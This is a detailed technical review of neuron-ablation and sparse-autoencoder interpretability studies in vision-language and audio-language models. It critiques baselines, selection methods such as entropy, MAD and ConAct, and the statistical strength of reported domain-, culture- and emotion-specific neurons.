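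Newer models would make the medical test much more informative. According to *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-VL-2B scores 48.7% on the PMC-VQA test set without any extra training, with a 95% interval from 46.6% to 50.9%. A version fine-tuned on medical questions scores 64.9%. These scores are 18 and 34 points above the "B" strategy, so a loss of medical ability would have room to appear. (Not every recent model would do, since InternVL2-2B scores only 31.7%.)

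A model can also score fairly high on remote sensing by guessing, because many of the questions have only two possible answers. *From Easy to Hard* (2022) reports that 26% of the questions in the high-resolution dataset are about counts, 26% about whether something is present, 33% about comparisons and 15% about areas. Presence and comparison questions call for "yes" or "no", so a model that guessed at random on these and got everything else wrong would score about 30%. If Huo and colleagues' sample has the same mix, the smaller LLaVA-NeXT scored about 13 points above that level and InstructBLIP scored 5 points above it.

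LLaVA-NeXT's loss of 4.0 points is almost a third of what it scored above this guessing floor, which is a considerable effect if it is real. But the loss could also come from a shift in how often the model answers "yes" or "no". Suppose the correct answer to the yes-or-no questions is "no" 60% of the time. A model that switched from always answering "no" to always answering "yes" would lose 12 points overall without ever using the image. Separate scores for the four question types would help, because such a shift would not easily explain a drop in counting accuracy. According to *From Easy to Hard*, models trained on this dataset answer at least 85% of the presence and comparison questions correctly, so the images do contain much of the information that the models tested here fail to use.

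A model can earn almost none of the document score without reading the page, so guessing hardly affects these results. The smaller LLaVA-NeXT scored 59.2 and lost only 2.2 points when Huo and colleagues switched off all 843 of its document neurons. Even with the cautious margin, which treats the two scores as coming from separate samples of 1,000 questions, a true loss of more than about 6.5 points is unlikely. The 13B model lost nothing, and InstructBLIP, which already scored low, lost 0.2 points. LLaVA-NeXT can read documents almost as well without these neurons, which is the clearest negative result in the experiment.

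### The doubtful driving baseline

Huo and colleagues suggest that removing domain-specific information may sometimes help, citing the smaller LLaVA-NeXT's rise in driving accuracy from 20.6% to 24.2%. They leave the explanation for future work. On 500 questions, the model went from 103 to 121 correct answers. Chance could account for this 3.6-point rise, because the margin of error is 5.2 points when the two results are treated as separate samples.

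A more serious problem is that the driving gain also appears when only the projector's 13 driving neurons are switched off. In a separate measurement on the same model, Huo and colleagues report that switching off the projector's neurons changes the last hidden state by 0.0%. The model computes its next word from that state, so its answers and score should have been practically the same as the intact model's.

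Something else must have differed between the runs. Perhaps the intact model received a slightly different prompt, for example one without the paragraph about being installed in a car. The answers may also have varied at random. Huo and colleagues generated them by beam search, which keeps several candidate answers and extends the most probable ones, but they also list a temperature of 0.9, which normally matters only when the program picks words at random. If random picking was on, two runs of the same intact model could have produced different scores. In either case, the score with the projector neurons off is arguably a better baseline than 20.6%, and using it would remove most of the gain.

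LLaVA-NeXT's baseline of 20.6% on LingoQA is also surprisingly low. An older LLaVA that Marcu and colleagues tested without training on LingoQA scored 49.4% when they asked for concise answers and 41.8% when they didn't. Lingo-Judge even accepted 26.2% of a set of GPT-4V answers that they label "incorrect", presumably because they had asked for wrong answers.

Huo and colleagues' prompt may be part of the reason, because it tells LLaVA-NeXT to answer with a single word or phrase. Some LingoQA questions ask for the car's current action and its justification, which are hard to fit into a phrase. If switching off neurons made the model follow this instruction less often and write longer answers, its score could rise without any improvement in how well it interprets the road. Lingo-Judge also makes many mistakes with this family of models. Its verdicts matched those of human markers on only 81%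 of the older LLaVA's concise answers. That rate would mean more than 90 wrong verdicts on 500 questions, compared with a gain of only 18.

Both smaller models also have the same driving baseline, 103 correct answers out of 500. This could be a copying error or chance, since two equally good models would tie about 3% of the time if their errors were independent. The 13B model's driving results are also puzzling. Its scores fit neither 500 questions nor 201, and its score drops by 1.3 points when only nine projector neurons are off, while its medical, document and remote-sensing scores don't change when their projector neurons are off. Until someone repeats the driving runs with identical settings, neither the gains nor the losses in this column are good evidence about driving neurons.

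### Random neurons and neurons from other domains

Even if a repeat of the experiment confirmed the remote-sensing loss, its meaning would be unclear. Huo and colleagues do not report accuracy with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons switched off, or accuracy on remote-sensing questions with another domain's neurons off, such as the document neurons. They did use random neurons when measuring hidden states. Remote sensing also has the most neurons in both LLaVA-NeXT models, so its questions were tested with the most neurons switched off. In the smaller model, this was about 2,600 neurons for remote sensing, compared with 843 for documents. That difference may explain the larger loss on remote sensing.

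*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about speech recordings, included both controls. It compares several ways of selecting neurons for particular emotions, including the entropy method from which Huo and colleagues derived theirs. On IEMOCAP, a dataset of acted conversations, switching off random neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, and switching off an emotion's own neurons, as selected by entropy, lowered it by the same amount. The entropy result alone could have suggested that the model didn't need emotion-selective neurons.

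But a different selection rule, labelled MAD, found neurons with much larger effects in the same model. Accuracy on an emotion fell by 12.9 points without its own MAD neurons, and by only 0.1 points without those of other emotions. The small effects in *MMNeuron* may likewise reflect how Huo and colleagues selected the neurons. The entropy method did better in another model, Audio Flamingo 3, where switching off the neurons it selected for an emotion lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on that emotion and 0.8 points on others.

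The same model shows why a large drop alone would not have proved that the neurons Huo and colleagues found were specific to a domain either. Switching off neurons selected by a rule labelled LAP, which presumably ranks them by how often they fire, caused a loss of 32.9 points when they were the tested emotion's own neurons and 33.1 points when they were those of other emotions, so these neurons were important to the model in general and not specific to any one emotion.

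### How much damage the models can absorb

The effects may also be small because Huo and colleagues switched off so few neurons. In the vision encoder of the smaller LLaVA-NeXT, they switched off between 65 and 465 per domain, less than 0.5% of the encoder's neurons. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tests how many neurons InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 can lose before they fail. LLaVA-1.5 is an earlier version of LLaVA with the same number of neurons in each module as the smaller LLaVA-NeXT.

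Each model received 300 photographs from each of ten categories, such as dogs, cars and cups, with the prompt "Describe the object in this image". The neurons in each module were then ranked by importance. For LLaVA, importance was the average size of a neuron's activation. For InstructBLIP, this was multiplied by the gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the neuron would affect the model's error. The top neurons were set to zero, in gradually increasing numbers, and the model described 100 further photographs per category.

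Two measures help show whether switching off neurons has damaged a model's use of the image or its ability to produce language. The CLIP score measures how well a description matches the photograph. It is around 30 before neurons are switched off, and Lu and colleagues treat 22 or less as a match no better than chance. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under the model, and an increase of tenfold or more indicates that the model's language has broken down. If the CLIP score falls below 22 while perplexity stays fairly stable, the model still writes fluently, but its descriptions no longer reflect the image.

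The table compares the number of neurons that had to be removed, which varied by category, with the number that Huo and colleagues switched off for a domain.

| Module | Neurons in module | Removed before failure (Lu and colleagues) | Off per domain (Huo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, vision encoder | 98,304 | 17,500–30,000 | 65–465 |
| LLaVA, projector | 4,096 | 2,500–4,000 | 8–20 |
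| LLaVA, language model | 352,256 | 5 | 423–2,120 |
| InstructBLIP, vision encoder | 239,616 | 20,000–62,500 | 94–916 |
| InstructBLIP, language model | 352,256 | 1,200–10,600 | 410–1,567 |

Lu and colleagues had to remove 17% to 30% of the neurons in LLaVA's vision encoder, starting with the most active, before its descriptions no longer matched the photographs. Even 17% is almost 38 times the largest group that Huo and colleagues switched off in the same encoder. The encoder would therefore be expected to cope with the loss of a few hundred neurons. The 5% cutoff would have selected up to 3,046 neurons for a domain, about 3% of the encoder, but Huo and colleagues don't report accuracy at that cutoff.

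The comparison has limits, because failure in this test means that a description no longer fits a photograph of a dog or a cup. Counting small buildings or reading a ZIP code takes finer detail, so a model might lose those abilities after far fewer neurons are removed. Lu and colleagues also removed the neurons with the largest activations for everyday objects, and a smaller group chosen to disrupt medical images might be enough to do so. The 17% to 30% figure therefore shows how robust the encoder is for simple descriptions, but it doesn't set a minimum for damage in other domains.

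In the language model, by contrast, switching off just five neurons stopped LLaVA-1.5 from producing meaningful text for any category. The five were the same each time, three in the second layer and two in the second-to-last. (Lu and colleagues report only four for the output of the feed-forward network, but those are entries in its output vector, not neurons in the sense used here.) Prompts without an image failed too, so the problem lies in the language model itself and provides little evidence about vision.

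Huo and colleagues switched off hundreds or thousands of neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's language model, and it continued to answer. The two results are compatible because the selection methods tend to pick different neurons. A neuron that is important for every category is probably active for every kind of image, and the entropy method skips neurons whose activity is evenly spread. It therefore tends to leave out the neurons the model depends on most, which would keep the effect on accuracy small however many domain-selective neurons were switched off.

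Lu and colleagues made InstructBLIP fail on photographs of cars by removing 1,200 important neurons from its language model. Huo and colleagues switched off 1,567 driving neurons in the same language model, and the driving score went up, so the small number of neurons can't explain the lack of damage in this case. Lu and colleagues also found that removing as many random neurons as important ones had a negligible effect, which partly supplies the control that *MMNeuron* lacks. But their measures are too coarse to rule out a loss of a few points in accuracy, which is the size of the effects in question.

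The Q-Former was also sensitive to small losses. InstructBLIP's descriptions stopped matching the photographs when Lu and colleagues masked only 30 to 150 of the 9,216 units they considered, though the text remained fluent. Huo and colleagues switched off 39 to 334 neurons in the same module, but no score in the table fell by more than 1.6 points. The two studies may not have counted the same kind of unit, since the totals in *MMNeuron* imply about 73,700 neurons in the Q-Former, eight times as many. Still, masking a few units can stop the model from describing the image correctly if they are chosen for their influence on the output. Huo and colleagues' selection method therefore needs testing before the small changes in accuracy can be treated as evidence against the importance of domain information.

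## Comparing selection methods on neurons for national cultures

One direct test of the entropy method is to compare it with other ways of choosing neurons, switching off the same number in the same model. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025) did this in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, with images grouped by national culture rather than by domain. They looked for neurons that fire more for one culture than for others, then checked whether switching them off impaired the model's answers to questions about that culture in particular.

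The questions come from CVQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about photographs from many countries, such as one of tilgul, an Indian sweet made from sesame seeds and jaggery. CVQA labels each question with a country and a language, which gives 39 subsets. Zhao and colleagues merged the six Indian subsets into one culture, and did the same with the four Indonesian subsets and the seven in Spanish. They treated the remaining 22 as separate cultures, for a total of 25. They used CVQA's English translations so that a neuron responding to Hindi text could not be mistaken for one that responds to India.

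All 25 groups share one benchmark and one question format, which largely avoids *MMNeuron*'s difficulty in telling a domain from its dataset. Zhao and colleagues chose the neurons on one half of the questions (5,178) and measured accuracy on the other half (5,196). Most of the scores also had room to fall. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored between 40% and 74% depending on the culture, while guessing among four options would earn 25%. (Pangea-7B, another of the models, scored only 23% on the Japanese questions.)

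The third model, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B, is a version of LLaVA-NeXT that uses Mistral instead of Vicuna as its language model. In all three models, Zhao and colleagues examined only the language model and switched off 1% of its neurons for each culture, about 5,300 in Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea and 4,600 in LLaVA. Huo and colleagues divided their 1% among five domains, so they switched off at most 2,120 language-model neurons at once in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT.

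### Five ways to choose the neurons

Zhao and colleagues recorded how often each neuron's gate was above zero, using only questions that the intact model answered correctly. This gives every neuron a firing rate for each culture. They then compared five selectors, meaning rules for turning these rates into a list of neurons to switch off:

- Random selection draws neurons from all layers and uses the same list for every culture.
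- Activation probability (LAP) takes the neurons with the highest firing rate for the culture.
- Activation probability entropy (LAPE) is the entropy score that Huo and colleagues adapted, with two further steps described below.
- Mean activation difference (MAD) takes the neurons whose rate for the culture is furthest from their average rate over all cultures, in either direction.
- Contrastive activation margin (ConAct), which Zhao and colleagues introduced, takes a neuron's highest rate minus its second-highest rate. The neuron can only count for the culture with the highest rate.

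Suppose there were four cultures and three neurons with the following firing rates.

| | Steady neuron | Shared neuron | Peaked neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate for Japan | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Rate for Brazil | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Rate for Kenya | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Rate for Norway | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| LAP score for Japan | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Entropy (low means selective) | 1.39 | 0.98 | 1.37 |
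| MAD score for Japan | 0 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| ConAct score for Japan | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |

If each method could select only one neuron for Japan, LAP would choose the steady neuron, which fires for everything. Entropy and MAD would choose the shared neuron, and ConAct would choose the peaked one. Entropy depends on the ratios between the rates, and 0.70 is only 1.4 times 0.50, so the peaked neuron's entropy is close to the maximum of ln 4 (1.39). ConAct uses the difference between the rates, so a margin of 0.20 counts in full even if the neuron also fires often for other cultures.

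The example also shows a weakness of MAD. The shared neuron scores 0.25 for Kenya as well, although it hardly ever fires there. Switching it off as a "Kenya neuron" would mostly affect Japan and Brazil. ConAct avoids this, but it misses neurons that two cultures share equally, even if they are important to both.

For the entropy selector, Zhao and colleagues first discarded neurons whose highest rate fell below the 95th percentile of all rates. They then formed a pool of low-entropy neurons from the rest, with up to five times as many neurons as the final list. For each culture, they selected the neurons in the pool that fired most often. This last step may give many cultures nearly the same list. A typical neuron's rates vary little between cultures, with an average standard deviation of 0.015 in Qwen2.5-VL and 0.020 in LLaVA, so a neuron that ranks high for one culture will often rank high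 for others. Zhao and colleagues don't report how much the lists overlap. ConAct assigns each neuron to one culture, so its lists can't overlap.

### Damage to a culture's own questions and to others

To measure selectivity, Zhao and colleagues switched off each culture's neurons and tested the model on that culture's questions (self-deactivation) and on those of every other culture (cross-deactivation). The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points. In cells with two numbers, the first is for self-deactivation and the second is for cross-deactivation.

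| Selector | Qwen2.5-VL | Pangea | LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.19 | +1.02 | −0.50 |
| LAP | +0.96 / +1.07 | +1.00 / +0.89 | −2.50 / −2.74 |
| Entropy | +0.56 / +0.61 | −0.74 / −0.37 | −4.43 / −4.44 |
| MAD | −4.64 / −1.31 | −4.20 / −1.34 | −1.46 / −0.53 |
| ConAct | −5.52 / −0.64 | −4.33 / −0.72 | −1.39 / −0.63 |

The self-cross gap is the change on a culture's own questions minus the change on other cultures' questions, so a large negative gap means selective damage. For the entropy neurons, the gap is −0.05 points in Qwen2.5-VL, −0.38 in Pangea and +0.01 in LLaVA. For the ConAct neurons, it is −4.88, −3.61 and −0.76, respectively.

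In Qwen2.5-VL, ConAct found neurons that matter for particular cultures, while entropy found none. Both methods used the same recorded activations, and the tests turned off the same number of neurons for each. MAD gave a similar result for emotions in speech.

LLaVA's accuracy on a culture's questions fell by 4.4 points without that culture's entropy neurons, almost nine times the loss from removing the random neurons. But accuracy on the other cultures' questions fell by the same amount, so the neurons were useful in general rather than specific to any culture. The 4.0-point loss on remote sensing in the smaller LLaVA-NeXT could have the same explanation.

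Accuracy also doesn't show how many answers an intervention changes. Zhao and colleagues therefore report the flip rate, the share of questions on which the model's answer changes, whether or not either answer is correct. Switching off the LAP neurons in Qwen2.5-VL changed 17% of its answers, but accuracy rose by only about one point because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Switching off the entropy neurons changed 4.6% of answers, about the same as for random neurons (4.7%). Switching off the ConAct neurons changed 12.6% of answers to questions about their own culture and 4.3% of answers to the other questions, where the effect was no larger than for random neurons.

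### How firm the culture result is

Zhao and colleagues report no significance tests, but the flip rates allow a rough estimate of the margins of error. Most cultures have between 100 and 200 test questions. If each culture counts equally in the average, the 5.5-point loss with ConAct in Qwen2.5-VL has a 95% margin of error of at most about 1.2 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In LLaVA, the gap is 0.76 points and the margin is roughly one point, so the evidence for selective neurons there is weak. The random control is also limited, since they used only one random list per model.

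The two strong results come from closely related models. Pangea's language model is built on Qwen2, the direct predecessor of the language model in Qwen2.5-VL, and Pangea and Qwen2.5-VL have similar layer patterns. ConAct's success may therefore depend on the Qwen family, and the models in *MMNeuron* use a different language model, Vicuna.

Zhao and colleagues expected ConAct to do best in Qwen2.5-VL and Pangea because about 12% and 10% of the neurons in those models have firing rates whose standard deviation across cultures exceeds their mean, compared with 0.03% in LLaVA. The prediction held, but the reason is doubtful. No neuron in Qwen2.5-VL has a standard deviation above 0.171, so every neuron that meets this condition is active on fewer than about one token in six on average, and many are probably active on far fewer. The high percentages may reflect many rarely active neurons in the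 Qwen models rather than many neurons with strong cultural preferences.

Selectivity also weakened when the groups were more alike. Zhao and colleagues repeated the ConAct test in Qwen2.5-VL on each of the six Indian subsets. Switching off a subset's own neurons changed its accuracy by −3.0 to +4.0 points, with the largest gain on the Marathi questions. These subsets have only 100 to 143 test questions each, so four points is about four to six answers. Among the Spanish-speaking countries, Mexico lost 6.8 points and Chile 5.1, but the others lost little or nothing. Switching off the neurons chosen for one Spanish-speaking country often changed 7.5% to 12% of the answers about another, compared with an average of 4.3% between the 25 main groups. Mexico and Chile presumably share more visual features than India and Norway do.

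### What carries over to medical images and documents

The culture study is a good reason to doubt that Huo and colleagues found the neurons that matter most for each domain, but the tasks differ in several ways, so it doesn't prove that they missed those neurons.

With 25 cultures, a neuron can have low entropy even if it fires for four or five of them. Most of the culture photographs also show people, food, buildings and landscapes, and a chest X-ray and a scanned letter differ far more than two national dishes do. Firing rates probably differ more between medical and document images as well, which would make selective neurons easier to find by entropy. Huo and colleagues also used a threshold to assign neurons to domains, instead of ranking a pool of neurons by firing rate. If the ranking step made the culture lists alike, part of the failure was due to that step rather than to entropy.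 Zhao and colleagues left out the vision encoder, where Huo and colleagues also found selective neurons, so they did not test the effect of switching those off.

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, tested the entropy ranking in another setting, with tasks instead of domains. They took 12,000 everyday photographs and had the models answer questions about them, read text in them, write captions and match images to captions. They then switched off the top 1% of neurons under several rankings and reported the relative drop in score, averaged over the four tasks:

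| Neurons off | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2% | 2.0% |
| Entropy | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Activation probability | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| HONES | 18.4% | 21.9% |

HONES, the paper's own method, first looks for attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention) whose disruption lowers the score on a task. It then calculates how strongly each neuron's output pushes the model towards the words of the correct answer, and how much of that push disappears when those heads are disrupted. Neurons whose push drops the most rank highest. Because HONES uses the correct answers and the entropy method does not, HONES should be expected to find neurons with larger effects.

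Entropy did better than random selection on captions, with drops of 12.2% and 6.2% compared with 2.3% and 3.3%. The averages need some caution, however, because in both models the text-reading figures for the entropy method and two other baselines are identical to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error. Wang and colleagues also don't report how the entropy neurons for one task affect the others, so their comparison measures importance rather than selectivity.

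They did make that comparison for their own neurons. Switching off neurons that ranked high for several tasks generally did more damage than switching off neurons that ranked high for only one, which is a problem for methods that look for exclusive neurons. If image domains work the same way, the neurons that matter most for reading an X-ray may also help with photographs and aerial tiles. ConAct would then miss them, as the entropy score does.

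A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no repeat of Huo and colleagues' experiment on medical, satellite, driving or document images with newer models. Testing ConAct and MAD on these domains would need little new data, because both use the same firing rates as the entropy score and could be computed from Huo and colleagues' recordings. It would take more computation to test each group's neurons on all five domains and compare them with several random lists of the same size.

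### Emotions and other attributes in speech

Zhao also led the study of emotion neurons in speech discussed earlier. The culture study cites it as work on domain-knowledge neurons, although the emotion study contains no image domains. The emotion study applies the same five selectors to three models, turning off 0.5% of the neurons. The entropy neurons were less selective than ConAct's in all three models. Averaged over three collections of recordings, the self-cross gaps were −15.3 points for ConAct and +1.0 for entropy in Qwen2.5-Omni, −12.1 and +0.1 in Kimi-Audio, and −15.3 and −4.6 in Audio Flamingo 3.

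*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* also tests its neurons across datasets, which still needs to be done for the remote-sensing neurons. Switching off neurons chosen on one collection of speech often damaged recognition of the same emotion in another collection, with different speakers and recording conditions. The transfer was uneven and least stable for neutral speech.

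Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, compared broader groups, using models that had to recognise a speaker's emotion, gender or language, or the animal in a recording. For a label such as "angry", they ranked neurons by how far their average activation exceeded the average for the other labels. They made one ranking from recordings and another from written descriptions such as "The speaker feels angry", then kept the neurons near the top of both. They also measured the product of the gate and the up value, instead of only checking the sign of the gate.

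Lin and colleagues then switched off increasing numbers of the neurons for a whole task, until accuracy fell by more than a tenth and stayed down. In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition began to fail with 1,618 neurons off, while the other three tasks did not fail until 71,812 were off. The targeted task failed first in ten of the twelve combinations of model and task. One of those ten results is uncertain, because gender recognition in Audio Flamingo 3 failed first in only 39% of resamples of the test questions.

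The two exceptions were animal sounds and spoken language in DeSTA2.5-Audio, where the targeted task and the others began to fail at the same point. Its developers kept the language model frozen during audio training, as InstructBLIP's did during image training. Freezing might explain why the neurons were less specialised, but DeSTA2.5-Audio also comes from a different model family and receives a written transcript of any speech. Lin and colleagues could not separate these possible causes.

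Recognising an emotion and recognising an animal are very different tasks, so this experiment is more like the study of five image domains than the culture study is. But it can't show whether the neurons for "angry" are separate from those for "sad", because Lin and colleagues switched off the neurons for all emotions together. Their method of switching off growing numbers of neurons is worth copying, since Huo and colleagues report accuracy at only one cutoff.

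### When text domains have separable neurons

Some groupings may have no neurons selective for them. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for such neurons in three text-only models, using two sets of four domains. One set was broad school subjects, such as biomedicine and quantitative reasoning, and the other was English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. They divided each neuron's average activation in one domain by the sum of its averages in all four, so a neuron with no preference would have a share of 25% in each.

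For the languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 60% in one domain. For the school subjects, none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models did, although a small classifier could identify the subject from the models' activations with more than 85% accuracy. A model can thus contain clear information about a domain without neurons that are largely specific to it.

Armstrong and colleagues then switched off the 2% of neurons with the strongest preference for each domain and subtracted the effect of switching off an equal number of random neurons. For languages and code, the model's loss on the targeted domain rose by 1.8 to 3.4 nats on average, while its loss on the other domains hardly changed. A rise of 3.4 nats means that the model assigns the correct next word fragment about one-thirtieth of the probability it did before.

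The preprint describes the damage for school subjects as "flat", but its figures suggest otherwise. Accuracy fell by 0.12 to 0.18 on the subject itself and by 0.03 to 0.08 on the others, presumably as fractions of one. The preprint also states that the first drop was never more than 2.4 times the second. This is inconsistent with the ranges, because the model with the smallest loss on other subjects (0.031) would have a ratio of at least 3.9. The preprint still contains placeholder references, so an error in one of the figures wouldn't be surprising. If the ranges are correct, the subject neurons had partly selective effects, though none was close to exclusive.

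Their explanation is that separate neurons develop only where the training data use different words and symbols, as Chinese and English do, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary. This fits the results, but two levels, language and subject, are a small basis for a general rule, and Armstrong and colleagues also scored the models differently at each level. For images, the rule could predict either shared or separate neurons. The image features of the five domains form separate clusters, which makes the domains look more like languages than subjects. But a language model such as Vicuna learned about medicine and driving mostly from text, where the two subjects share a language.

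The same experiments show why testing only a few other domains can be misleading. Switching off the code neurons lowered accuracy on a set of mathematical word problems by 16 to 24 points more than switching off random neurons, although the problems are in ordinary English. A neuron can fire selectively for one domain and still be important for another. If remote-sensing neurons also helped a model count objects in street scenes, a test on documents would not reveal it.

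The form of a question can also affect which neurons look selective. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked neurons in six text models by the size of their contribution to a layer's output. When they took the top 6.25% for domains such as medicine, mathematics and code, lists from two samples of the same domain shared 58% to 74% of their neurons, and lists from different domains shared 15% to 24%. Random lists would share about 6%. When only the format changed within a content category, from multiple choice to free writing, the overlap averaged 35% across several list sizes, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format.

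Only the medical questions in *MMNeuron* are multiple-choice, so some of its medical neurons may be responding to that format, unless Huo and colleagues left out the answer options when they selected neurons. Repeating the selection on a second medical dataset with open questions would show how many of them are still selected.

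## Sparse-autoencoder features as an alternative to single neurons

The experiments so far rank and switch off single neurons. This works best if each neuron responds to one kind of pattern, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an older image classifier, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Superposition is the usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated patterns. A network has more patterns to represent than it has neurons, so it gives each pattern a direction, meaning a particular combination of values across many neurons. These directions overlap, so each neuron takes part in several of them.

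Superposition could explain two of Huo and colleagues' results. If a neuron takes part in one pattern for the edges of ribs and another for lines of print, the entropy method could assign it to both the medical and the document domain, as it does with many neurons. And if the rib pattern involves 200 neurons and the method selects ten of them, the model may still detect ribs after losing those ten.

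### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover the patterns themselves. Researchers train it on activations recorded from a finished model, whose own weights stay fixed. It has two steps:

z = S(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here x is a vector of activations. The encoder (E and b) turns it into a longer vector z, and the sparsity rule S sets most entries of z to zero. The decoder (D and c) rebuilds an approximation of x, written x̂. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of D is that feature's direction. The columns form the dictionary. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared distance between x and x̂.

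An ordinary autoencoder compresses x into a shorter vector. *Position* (2025) explains that a sparse autoencoder can use a longer vector, z, because only a few entries may be active at once. One common sparsity rule, TopK, keeps only the k largest entries of z. Another sets negative entries to zero and adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the sum of the entries.

Suppose two neurons represent three patterns. Rib edges give the values (1, 0), print gives (0, 1) and road markings give (0.71, 0.71), so the first neuron is active for both ribs and road markings. An autoencoder with one feature per neuron needs both features to rebuild the road markings, with a total activity of 1.42. If it has a third feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71), it needs only that one, with a value of 1. The sparsity rule favours this solution, as long as road markings are common enough in the training data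 for the autoencoder to learn a feature for them.

### Naming and steering features in LLaVA-NeXT

Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models* (ICCV 2025), applied this method to a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on LLaMA-3-8B. They trained the autoencoder on hidden states from the 25th layer, using about 779,000 of the model's own fine-tuning samples. It has 131,072 features (32 for each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state), of which 256 are active on each token. The hidden state combines the output of all earlier layers, so these features are not just a decomposition of the neuron activations in one feed-forward network.

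To name a feature, Zhang and colleagues searched 46,684 images for the five that activated it most. They hid everything except the most active patches and asked a larger model, LLaVA-OV-72B, what the visible regions had in common. The names included French fries, railway tracks and bird wings.

Another program then outlined the named thing in each image. On a subset of 5,000 features, the average intersection over union (the overlap between the outline and the active region, divided by the total area they cover) was 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random images. GPT-4o accepted 89% of the 600 names it checked, while human experts accepted 75% in a separate test of 60 names. The gap was largest for colours, where GPT-4o accepted 92% and the experts 60%.

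These scores show that the names usually describe something in the most active regions. But the overlap score uses the same five images that produced the name, so a name can score well even if the feature doesn't respond to most other pictures of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues didn't score single neurons this way, so their results don't show that features are easier to name than neurons.

They then steered the model by setting a feature to a fixed value while it generated an answer. With a feature for people eating set to 50, the model was asked for a story about Alice and Bob and wrote one about greed. Steering with a feature that responded to pictures of chairs produced a story about a chairman. A feature's name can therefore accurately describe the images that activate it but be a poor guide to its effect on the text.

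Steering changed the answer for only 11 of 100 object features when the model was given a blank white image and asked "What do you see in this image?" According to the 2024 preprint's appendix, GPT-4o rated the relevance of steered answers at 6.36 out of 10, compared with 2.02 for a random selection. The 6.36 average presumably covers only the 11 features that changed the answer, because 89 unchanged descriptions of a blank image would have lowered it considerably.

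The appendix also describes a test on 100 questions designed to provoke hallucinations. Setting one feature to a high value improved nine answers, worsened two and left 89 the same. An exact test on the 11 changed answers gives p = 0.065, so the gain could be chance. The appendix describes the feature as irrelevant to the questions, so even a real gain would be little evidence of what the feature represents.

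Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, also found directions for many everyday object categories in LLaVA-NeXT's hidden states. Targeted edits to these directions changed the model's output. Image and text features were mostly separate, but more were shared in deeper layers.

### Whether "medical" is one feature or many

A chest X-ray can show fluid around the lungs, an enlarged heart or a pacemaker. Under the five-domain entropy score, neurons for all of these count as medical. In *MEDSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) looked for more specific features in MedCLIP, a model trained to match chest X-rays with radiology reports. They used images from CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays with labels for medical findings.

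A sparse autoencoder turns the 512 units of MedCLIP's final image vector into 8,192 features. Only 16 of these (about 0.2%) are active per image, but they reproduce 98% of the variance. About 30% of the features are dead, meaning they are never active.

Renzulli and colleagues measured selectivity using 200 images for each of the 14 CheXpert labels. For each unit or feature, they correlated its activation with every label, took the absolute values, divided each by their sum, and calculated the entropy in bits. Unlike the score in *MMNeuron*, this one uses medical findings as categories and correlations instead of firing rates.

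| | Raw MedCLIP units | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Total number | 512 | 8,192 |
| Average entropy | 2.38 bits | 2.25 bits |
| Equivalent number of equally weighted labels | 5.2 | 4.8 |
| Names with detection accuracy above 70% | 2 | 21 |

The third row converts entropy into an effective number of labels, since a unit equally correlated with n labels has an entropy of log₂ n bits. By this measure, the typical feature still correlates with almost five labels, hardly fewer than the typical raw unit. Part of the small improvement may come from selection, because Renzulli and colleagues tried several autoencoders and chose the one with the lowest entropy on these same images. However, findings such as fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart often occur together, so even a feature for one finding would correlate with several labels.

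MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, named each feature from 15 images that strongly activated it and 15 that activated it moderately. As a test of each name, MedGemma judged which images matched it, out of 30 that activated the feature and 30 that did not. The best name, which described severe fluid in the lungs with trapped air, scored 82%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Names for 21 features passed, compared with two for raw units, but there are 16 times as many features as raw units. Renzulli and colleagues don't state how many of each they tested. If they tested all of them, 0.39% of the raw units and 0.26% of the features passed, or 0.37% of the features that aren't dead. Guessing on 60 images reaches 70% accuracy about once in 750 attempts, so seven or eight of the roughly 5,700 live features would pass by chance. Their plot of accuracies is better evidence for the features,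 because high scores were relatively more common for features than for raw units or for features with shuffled names.

Several of the 21 names are nearly the same. Two features are called "Right-sided pleural effusion with loculations" and "Right-sided pleural effusion with possible loculations", and two others describe normal X-rays. Each pair may represent two visual patterns that MedGemma couldn't distinguish, or one pattern split between two features.

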